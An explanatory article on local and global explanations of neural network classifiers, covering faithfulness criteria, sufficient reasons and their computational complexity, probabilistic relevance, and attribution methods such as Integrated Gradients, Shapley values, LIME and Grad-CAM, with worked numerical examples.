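# Local and global explanations of neural network classifiers, and how to tell whether they are faithful

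## What local, global and faithful mean for an explanation of a classifier

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, one classifier might label a photograph "tabby cat", and another might label a loan application "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can contain millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a network labelled a particular photograph "tabby cat", so researchers use other methods to try to explain what it does. A local explanation describes why the classifier gave one particular input its label. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general, over all inputs or over all inputs of a class. Either kind can seem reasonable to a reader and still be wrong about the network, so researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful,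 meaning whether it describes what the classifier actually does.

### From an input to a logit

A neural network computes its answer in layers. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the standard layer as two operations. The layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adding a constant called a bias to each, and then passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two classes, a single logit is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition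 contest in 2012, had eight layers and 62 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

Logistic regression is a neural network reduced to one weighted sum. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, use it to show both local and global explanations. Suppose the model has two input features with weights 2 and −1 and no bias, and the input is (1, 3). Multiplying each feature by its weight gives +2 and −3, which add up to a logit of −1, or a probability of about 27% for the positive class. The two products are the local explanation because they show how much each feature contributed to this result. The two weights are the global explanation because they apply to every input. For example, one more unit of the first feature always adds 2 to the logit.

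The two explanations can rank the features differently. The first feature has the larger weight, but the second feature decided this case because its value was high. For the input (3, 1), the products are +6 and −1, so the first feature dominates. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a loan example of a similar difference. Income may explain the decision for one applicant well, in that the model would probably decide the same way for anyone with that income, whatever their age. It may explain much less across all applicants if outcomes depend on how features combine.

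The gap between global and local explanations does no harm in logistic regression, because anyone with the weights can compute the local explanation of any input by multiplying each weight by the matching feature value.

### Why a deep network breaks the link

A deep network has weights too, and for one input at a time it behaves like a single weighted sum. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, writes this out for a network without biases. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, so for a given input $x$ the ReLUs of layer $l$ amount to a diagonal matrix $D_l(x)$ of ones and zeros. Multiplying everything together gives the effective weights

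$$W_{\text{eff}}(x) = D_L(x)W_L \cdots D_2(x)W_2\,D_1(x)W_1,$$

and the network's output is exactly $W_{\text{eff}}(x)\,x$. The trained weights $W_l$ are fixed. The ones and zeros are not, so the effective weights change with the input.

Averaging local explanations can produce a misleading global one. Take a network with two ReLU units, one computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the other $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and let the logit be their sum. For the input (1, 3), only the second unit is active, the effective weights are (−1, +1), and the logit is 2. For (3, 1), only the first is active, the weights are (+1, −1), and the logit is also 2. The first feature counts against the class in one case and for it in the other. Averaging the two sets of weights gives zero for both features, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores its input.

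Real networks have far more than two such regimes. Balestriero and colleagues show that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear map (plus a constant) in each. They call deep networks "locally simple" but "globally complicated". Even a two-dimensional slice through the input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies contains a very large number of regions.

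The maps do show some structure, though. Ye trained a small network on handwritten digits, computed the effective weights for 1,000 test images and projected them onto a plane using t-SNE. After training, images of the same digit mostly sat close together, although the digit 1 stayed split into sub-clusters, plausibly because people write it in more than one style. This gives some reason to hope for explaining the classifier one class at a time, but the evidence is one picture from a small network, and t-SNE distorts distances.

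Language models behave in much the same way. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the nonlinear parts of several models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, at the values they took for one input text. The resulting matrices reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that exact input, and every new text needed new matrices. Wolf and colleagues see the same obstacle in B-cos networks, which are image classifiers designed so that every pass through the network reduces to one matrix. In their view, these networks explain single decisions well but provide no global explanation, because the matrix is different for each input.

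### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Papers on language processing had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about that process.

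In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use two extreme examples to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A copy of every weight in the network is a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. If a researcher instead asked people which features they would use for the task and presented their answers as the explanation, people would find it entirely plausible, but it would have no connection to the model.

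An explanation that looks absurd may still be correct, and inspecting the explanation alone can't show whether it is. Lyu and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and an explanation according to which it relies mainly on words like "the" and "a". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up a quirk of its training data, which a person debugging it would want to find.

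Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not depend on people's opinions of it or on the correct labels, since a method should explain mistakes as well as successes. They also exclude evidence that explanations help people work. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the system chose the words and punctuation marks at random.

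They also expect no explanation to be completely faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses something, and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses their definitions and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but adds the condition that it must be possible for an explanation to fail the check.

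### Three things writers mean by "faithful"

"Accurately reflects the process" is not yet something anybody can measure, and in practice writers mean different things by it.

Some researchers call an explanation faithful if it satisfies stated axioms. Wolf and colleagues use six, taken from earlier work on attribution, which scores input features by their share in an output. One of these, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. In the logistic regression, +2 and −3 pass because they add up to −1, but so would −0.5 and −0.5. That even split would lead a reader to expect a logit of −0.5 if the second feature were set to zero, but the logit would be +2. Another axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect, which rules out even splitting as a general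 method. Lyu and colleagues point out that failing an axiom can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing all of them does not prove it faithful. They also dispute the axiom that two models with identical outputs must get identical explanations, since models can reach the same outputs by quite different steps, as two sorting algorithms can.

Others mean that the explanation predicts what happens when somebody changes the input or the network. The score of −3 implies that setting the second feature to zero will raise the logit by 3, and it does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the requirement as

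$$|\Delta \ell - \Delta \hat{\ell}| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit, $\Delta \hat{\ell}$ is the change computed from the explanation's scores before anyone reruns the model, and $\xi$ is the error one will tolerate. They also require that training has prepared the model for the change in question, since a response to a bizarre input reveals little about ordinary ones.

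*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to the explanations that language models write of their own answers. An observer sees an answer with or without its explanation and must predict the model's output on a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. An explanation that adds up to the model's output at one input may still not predict its output at others. Golden's matrices, for example, reproduce the output almost perfectly at one input but cannot be relied on at a nearby one.

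The last meaning of "faithful" applies when the explanation is itself a model. Researchers fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the classifier, and then interpret the surrogate in the classifier's place. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a surrogate can match the classifier's outputs while using different features. For example, most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a surrogate based on race could imitate such a model fairly well, and a judge who relied on it would be misled about which features the model uses.

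Rudin thinks this happened to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Even if Rudin is right, COMPAS may still depend on race, but a surrogate's agreement with COMPAS cannot settle the question. Changing only the entry for race and rerunning the score would at least test whether COMPAS uses race directly.

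Of the three meanings, predicting the effect of changes is closest to what people usually want from the word "because", but it leaves a good deal open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if an explanation highlights one of two cats in a photograph, that cat may be enough to keep the label "cat", but deleting it may change nothing because the other cat remains. Whether the highlight is faithful depends on whether a reader takes it to mean "this was enough" or "this was needed". Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is one shared requirement that leaves such details unspecified, and that they have to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used.

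### Right numbers, wrong label

Many explanations label variables inside the network, and a label can be wrong even when the numerical contribution assigned to the variable is right. Madsen and colleagues call the accuracy of the contributions causal faithfulness and the accuracy of the labels semantic faithfulness. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes information about gender. Suppose the explanation gives this variable a contribution of +1.5 to some logit, and setting the variable to zero does lower the logit by 1.5. The explanation is then causally faithful, but its label is incomplete. An auditor who searches the list of concepts for gender will find nothing and may clear the model. Further experiments on the logit will not reveal the error, so someone has to examine what the variable responds to.

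Heat maps over images can lead to a similar mistake, although they contain no words. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map shows where the pixels that matter are, and the viewer infers that the network recognised a husky's face there.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

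Most of the methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a classifier that was trained without regard to being explained. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the output, as the products of weights and inputs are in logistic regression. Both kinds of model can have local and global explanations.

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a completely faithful post-hoc explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a reader cannot tell where. This argument works well against a surrogate for a whole classifier, but it is weaker against a local explanation, which can be exactly right about one input without being able to replace the model.

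Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. A three-rule list based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Both examples use data with meaningful features, however, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks brought large gains.

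Madsen and colleagues, who build interpretable language models at Guide Labs, attribute the problems with post-hoc methods to training. Standard training rewards only correct predictions, so a model's internal variables need not correspond to human concepts. A post-hoc explanation may still succeed, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Calling a model "inherently interpretable" does not guarantee that its built-in explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the label as a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words above others. Researchers took those weights as an explanation of the model's behavior until later experiments cast doubt on them.

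Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for whether a model is explainable. A model passes if somebody can state and verify what every component does and how the components combine. The second condition matters because someone could know that one component computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies them. A very large regression may fail this test, while a sparse neural network could pass. Merry and colleagues applied the full test to PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that clinicians in New Zealand use. They claim only that passing is sufficient for a model to be explainable, so a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way.

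The first step in explaining a classifier is to choose the scope of the explanation. US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to give the applicant the principal reasons, which calls for a local explanation. A bank deciding whether to adopt the scoring model needs a global explanation of how it treats applicants in general. The next step is to compute the explanation and test it against the classifier, using a test that fits what readers will take the explanation to mean. If the explanation fails, another method may do better. If every method fails, the remaining option is to use a different kind of classifier with a built-in explanation, which has to go through the same tests.

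## Choosing whether to explain one decision or the whole classifier

Whether to explain one decision or the whole classifier depends mostly on who needs the explanation. A refused loan applicant needs an explanation of only that decision, but a developer checking whether the classifier has learned a shortcut needs a wider one. If an image classifier recognises ships by the water around them, an explanation of its decision on one photograph may highlight the water, but that photograph could be unusual. The developer wants to know whether the classifier relies on water for the class "ship" in general, and perhaps whether it relies on backgrounds for every class.

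Local and global explanations each leave something out. The sufficient reason, a simple kind of explanation, has an exact definition for both scopes, so we can work out what each one omits.

### Sufficient reasons for one input and for all inputs

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the classifier's label, whatever the other features are. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define it for both scopes. A set $S$ is a local sufficient reason for an input $x$ if every input with the same values as $x$ on $S$ gets the same label as $x$. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible $x$. In symbols, the condition is

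$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x),$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes its values on $S$ from $x$ and all its other values from $z$. The local version must hold for every $z$ and one given $x$, and the global version for every $z$ and every $x$.

Suppose a bank's model computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, approving a loan (label 1) only if the applicant has a steady income ($x_1 = 1$) and no recent default ($x_2 = 1$). For an applicant with input (0, 1), feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the model refuses everyone without a steady income. Feature 2 alone is not sufficient, because the model approves (1, 1), which has the same value for feature 2. The global sufficient reason is {1, 2}, because one value alone doesn't always determine the label.

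The local reason {1} is all this applicant needs, but it doesn't show that defaults can affect a decision. A developer who looked only at applicants without a steady income might conclude that the model ignores defaults. The global reason {1, 2} lists the features involved but not how they combine. It would be the same if the bank approved anyone who met at least one condition, or anyone who met exactly one.

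For an image, a local sufficient reason is a set of pixels. In a photograph from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a subset of the pixels is enough on its own for the classifier to answer "ladybug". Removing a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary changes the answer to "leaf beetle". *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out that such a set can be correct and still mean little to a person, because the pixels need not form a recognisable part of the insect.

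### Why the smallest global reason is unique

The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so only small reasons are useful. Bassan and colleagues describe a simple method that starts with all the features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining features are still sufficient. The result is a minimal reason, meaning that no other feature can be removed without making it insufficient.

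For a single input, the result depends on the order in which the procedure tries to drop features. The bank's model refuses the applicant (0, 0) for either of two reasons, and the procedure ends with {2} if it tries to drop feature 1 first and with {1} if it tries to drop feature 2 first. With more features, the number of minimal local reasons can become very large. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if at least half of its $n$ features equal 1, applied to an input of all ones. Any half of the features is then a sufficient reason, and no smaller set is. Four features give 6 such reasons and twenty give 184,756, and the number grows roughly as $2^n/\sqrt{n}$. All of these reasons are correct, but an applicant who receives one learns nothing about the others.

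The order makes no difference for global explanations, because there is only one minimal global sufficient reason. If $S$ and $T$ are both global sufficient reasons, and $x$ and $z$ are any two inputs that agree on the features $S$ and $T$ share, then some input $w$ matches $x$ on $S$ and $z$ on $T$. This input has the same label as $x$, because they agree on $S$, and the same label as $z$, because they agree on $T$. So $x$ and $z$ have the same label, which means the shared features are also a global sufficient reason. If $S$ and $T$ were two different minimal reasons, their overlap would be a smaller one, which contradicts minimality.

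Unfortunately, the minimal global reason is unique because the definition is so strict. If changing feature $i$ alone changes the label of at least one input, no set without $i$ can be globally sufficient, because the two versions of that input agree on every other feature but have different labels. A feature that never changes any label can be left out. The minimal global reason is therefore just the set of features that the function depends on for at least one input.

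For an image network, that list may contain nearly every pixel. A pixel is included if changing it can change the label of even one possible image, and the possible images include noise that no camera would produce. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) accept in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that global reasons of this strict kind often include nearly all the features. The developer who worries about ships and water would then learn only that nearly every pixel can affect the label.

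### How hard the smallest reason is to find

A method also has to find the reason, and how hard this is depends on whether the explanation is local or global. The problem is to decide, for a given classifier and a number $k$, whether a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features exists. The local results below come from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), and Bassan, Amir and Katz proved the global ones.

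| Classifier | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every correct "no" has one, such as a counterexample. The hardest problems in a class are called complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level above NP and coNP, and even checking a proposed solution to a problem at that level can be coNP-complete.

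Linear models are easy to explain locally because each feature's effect on the score is known. For example, a model with binary features might approve when $4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2.5$ is positive. If the input is (1, 1, 1), changing features 1, 2 and 3 to 0 would lower the score by 4, 2 and 1 respectively. To find a smallest reason, meaning a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, we fix the features that could lower the score most, one at a time, until the rest can no longer overturn the decision. With feature 1 fixed, the score cannot fall below 1.5, so {1} is a smallest reason.

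The global problem is harder because the input is not fixed. Suppose a model with binary features approves when $3x_1 + 5x_2 + 9x_3 + 0.5x_4 - 8.25$ is positive. Feature 4 is so weak that it matters only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to exactly 8. Since 3 + 5 = 8, there is such an input, and there feature 4 moves the score from −0.25 to +0.25. If the constant were −10.25, some of the numbers would have to add up to 10, which is impossible, so feature 4 would never matter. With hundreds of long numbers, this is the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. The weights of a linear model explain its logit for every input, but the label changes only when the logit crosses zero, so somebody who can read every weight may still be unable to work out which features ever change a label.

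A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, and a decision tree is the most familiar kind. One can check whether a set of features is a global reason for a tree by comparing every pair of endpoints with different labels. The set fails if two inputs that agree on those features could reach the two endpoints of any pair. Only one minimal global reason exists, so dropping features one by one will find it. For a single input, the same procedure quickly finds a minimal reason but perhaps not the smallest, a contrast that *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) stresses. Finding the smallest may require searching exponentially many sets.

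Checking that a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's prediction is coNP-complete, for one input or for all inputs. Finding the smallest set that is sufficient for all inputs takes about one check per feature. Researchers can run these checks with a verification tool, a program that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. Finding the smallest set for a single input can take exponentially many checks. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), even finding a set for a single input whose size is within a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard.

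Bassan and colleagues call neural networks more "globally" than "locally" interpretable with respect to this problem, meaning that the global answer takes less computation in the worst case. That answer is also likely to list almost every pixel. The ranking depends on the problem. You can check whether a yes-or-no feature is necessary for one decision by changing that feature and running the network again, but checking whether it is necessary for every decision is coNP-complete.

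### Allowing exceptions

Much of the trouble comes from demanding that a reason hold without exception. A softer definition asks how often it holds. Koriche and Bounia, in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, whose loan example showed how income can explain one applicant's result better than the model's results in general, measure this as relevance. The local relevance of a set $K$ for an input $x$ is the probability that a random input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $K$ gets the same label. Global relevance is its average over random $x$:

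$$\Pr_{x,\; z \,:\, z_K = x_K}\,[\,f(x) = f(z)\,].$$

When all four inputs to the bank's AND model are equally likely and no features are fixed, two independently drawn inputs both get label 1 with probability 1/16 and both get label 0 with probability 9/16. The global relevance of the empty set is therefore 0.625. If feature 1 (income) is fixed at 0, the labels always match, and if it is fixed at 1, they match half the time, so its global relevance is the average, 0.75. Fixing both features gives 1. Income alone is a weaker explanation than 0.75 may suggest, because fixing no features already gives 0.625.

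The starting value, which is the score of the empty set, can be much higher. If a two-class classifier gives 90% of inputs the same label, two random inputs already get the same label 82% of the time. A relevance score needs to appear next to the empty set's score, because otherwise it may mostly reflect how unbalanced the labels are.

Adding a feature to a set can lower its local relevance. For the applicant (0, 1), the empty set has a local relevance of 0.75, because the model refuses three quarters of all inputs. Fixing only feature 2 at its value of 1 lowers this to 0.5, so knowing more about the applicant makes the refusal harder to predict. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature never lowers global relevance. So if dropping any single feature would take a set's global relevance below the required level, dropping several would as well, and a procedure that removes features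 one at a time can safely stop. However, the minimal global reason may no longer be unique. At a required level of 0.7, both {1} and {2} are minimal global reasons for AND, and other functions have exponentially many.

Bassan, Huang and Katz use this property to find minimal global reasons in polynomial time for any classifier that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, provided that the random inputs come from a fixed dataset. The matching local problem for neural networks is NP-hard. But in a dataset of photographs, the exact values of a few pixels may single out each picture. The only photograph that agrees with $x$ on those pixels is then $x$ itself, so the labels match trivially and a handful of arbitrary pixels scores 1. Koriche and Bounia similarly object that a dataset covers a negligible share of the possible inputs when there are many features, and they draw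 inputs from the whole space instead.

### Searching for the most relevant features

Drawing from the whole space makes an exhaustive calculation impossible for all but small problems, so Koriche and Bounia rewrite the classifier as a sum of simple patterns, known as its Fourier expansion. For AND, let $u_i$ be +1 when feature $i$ is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and let the labels be +1 and −1. Then

$$f = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2 + \tfrac12 u_1 u_2.$$

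They prove that the global relevance of a set $K$ is $(1 + W_K)/2$, where $W_K$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve no features outside $K$. Each squared coefficient here is 1/4. For the empty set, only the constant term counts, so the relevance is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Two terms count for {1}, which gives 0.75, and all four count for {1, 2}, which gives 1, as before.

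The method first estimates the large coefficients by running the classifier, without access to its internals, on many pairs of inputs that share some of their values. The squared coefficients sum to 1, so only a limited number can be large, and the search can skip whole families of terms whose combined weight is small. The method then discards features that contribute little to the remaining terms and tries every set of at most $k$ remaining features. With a probability that the user chooses, the relevance of the result is within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in $k$.

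Greedy selection, the obvious alternative, keeps adding whichever feature raises relevance most. It fails when features matter only in combination. Koriche and Bounia built a classifier in which one distracting feature raises relevance on its own, while several others raise it only when all are present. Greedy selection took the distracting feature and got no further in 28 of 30 runs with sets of three or more features. The Fourier method found the full set in all 40 runs.

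On ordinary data the gap was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia trained small neural networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features each and looked for the best sets of one to five features. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211, but greedy selection usually came very close when it missed. Greedy selection also finished in a fraction of a second, while the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five. The tests used a tolerance of 0.35. With two labels, relevance can only lie between 0.5 and 1, so the guarantee rules out little at that tolerance. The evidence for good performance therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

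The sets are easy to read. For a network trained on credit data, the best three features were whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Two applicants who match on all three get the same decision about 75% of the time. A bank could use this to see what the model mostly depends on, but it would not learn whether a longer loan helps or hurts an applicant, because the explanation lists features without giving a rule.

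The method also requires features with a few discrete values, so Koriche and Bounia turned every feature into a yes-or-no test. The method treats features as independent of one another, even when they are not. For example, the best set for a network trained on data about the COMPAS risk score contains the tests "older than 31" and "younger than 25", and the calculation includes imaginary people who pass both. With about 60 features, a run takes several hours and no feature passes the filter, so the method is far from usable on photographs.

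### Explanations that hold over a region

An explanation can cover one input, all inputs, or a region of any size in between. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), an explanation is a surrogate for the classifier over some region of inputs. It is local if the region is a small ball around one input, and global if the region covers every input people intend to use the classifier on.

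Sufficient reasons are more practical for images if they only have to hold near the original image. The strict definition requires the label to stay the same under any change to the pixels outside the reason, even one that turns the background into a picture of something else. *FAME* (2026) requires it to stay the same only under limited changes to the original image. Fewer pixels may then be enough, but the explanation doesn't guarantee the label for an image that differs by more than the limit.

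*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes larger regions with logical formulas. Every input that satisfies a formula is certain to get the stated class. Earlier methods set a separate range for each feature, but these formulas can relate features, for example by making the limit on a patient's cholesterol depend on age. The paper's tool starts from one input and proves that the network cannot give it any other class. It then uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to extract a looser condition under which the proof still works.

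For a network that predicts heart attacks from 13 features, computing a formula took 0.04 seconds per patient, and the formulas had about 51 inequalities. Further simplification could cut them to about four, but this took 17 seconds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, computing a formula took about 10 seconds. It contained 209 inequalities over 784 pixels, and the simplification didn't finish within the time limit. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it's hard to see how a person would use the digit formula.

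Using regions can also correct local scores that mix in the model's behavior on other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, take a model whose output is $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. For an input with negative $x_6$, small changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ don't affect the output. Shapley values, a common way to score features, can still give $x_3$ and $x_4$ credit because they average over altered inputs, including some where $x_6$ is positive. LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, has a similar problem. These scores would mislead someone who wants to know what the model used for this input, though $x_3$ might well matter to someone who could change $x_6$.

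Amoukou and Brunel instead measure how much worse the predictions become when a model can't use a given feature. They group inputs for which omitting the same features worsens predictions by similar amounts, then give each input the average scores of its group. On the function above, this method identified the right features 97% of the time, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. On a harder function with interacting features, it was right 67% of the time, and 94% when the researchers supplied the correct groups, so most of the errors came from the grouping.

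Grouping can also hide differences in behavior that an explanation should reveal. Suppose the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative. Leaving out a feature causes errors of the same size in both cases, so the method puts inputs with opposite behavior into the same group. Amoukou and Brunel found this case themselves and suggest fixing it by also recording the direction of each error.

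For image classifiers, the natural region to explain is often a class. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls explanations of classes and concepts "semi-local", and the developer with the ship classifier probably needs one of these. It can show that water matters for ships in general without listing every pixel that ever changes a label. It could still mislead if the classifier used water for ships at sea and something else for ships in dry dock, so the developer would also need to examine those groups separately.

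## Explaining one decision and testing the explanation

Most methods for explaining a single decision are attribution methods, which give each input feature a score. For a photograph, the features are pixels or patches, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map. The scores depend heavily on the method. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to a network that searches program code for security flaws. For the same piece of code, one method gave the function name "wcscpy" a positive score, another a negative score, and the third a score close to zero.

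The methods compute different things, so their results can differ even when each calculation is correct. A reader needs to know what a score measures before testing it.

### How the main methods compute their scores

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1x_2$ from two features, so its output for the input (1, 2) is 2. Let the baseline be (0, 0), so that a value of 0 stands for an absent feature. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0.

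The simplest score for feature $i$ is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. Here the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, so the scores are 2 and 1. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all the pixels of an image, but the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

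Several methods adjust the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 2 for both features in the example. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the heat maps look cleaner.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $\bar x$ to the input, then multiplying by the distance each feature has moved:

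$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient's average over the line is (1, ½). Multiplying by the distances 1 and 2 gives scores of 1 and 1.

Shapley values come from game theory. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

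$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the example, whichever feature arrives first changes nothing, and the second raises the output by 2. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each scores 1. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so the widely used SHAP methods usually estimate the average from a sample of sets. For images, they often hide whole groups of pixels at once.

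LIME fits its linear model around the input by running the classifier on many altered copies of it and finding the weighted sum of features that best reproduces the outputs, usually counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores, and they depend on how LIME alters the input. If it switches the two features on and off and counts all four combinations equally, the best fit has weights of 1 and 1. If it instead adds a little random noise to each feature, the weights are 2 and 1, like the gradient.

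Grad-CAM is a method for image networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small maps, called channels, each of which shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the logit of the class, $A^k_{uv}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. Software then stretches the small map $M$ to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM explains only how the network gets from these channels to the logit, not what the earlier layers do.

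### Why scores that add up can mispredict a removal

The product example gives these results:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME, features on or off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual drop after removal | 2 | 2 | 2 (both removed) |

The scores from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up to 2, so both methods satisfy completeness. However, a reader who sees a score of 1 may expect the output to fall by 1 when that feature alone is removed, but it falls by 2.

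No pair of scores can predict all three removals (each feature alone, and both together) by addition, because the two features work only together. To predict the single removals, the scores must be 2 and 2, but these add up to a drop of 4 when both features are removed, and the real drop is 2. Gradient times input predicts the single removals correctly here, and the complete methods predict the joint removal correctly.

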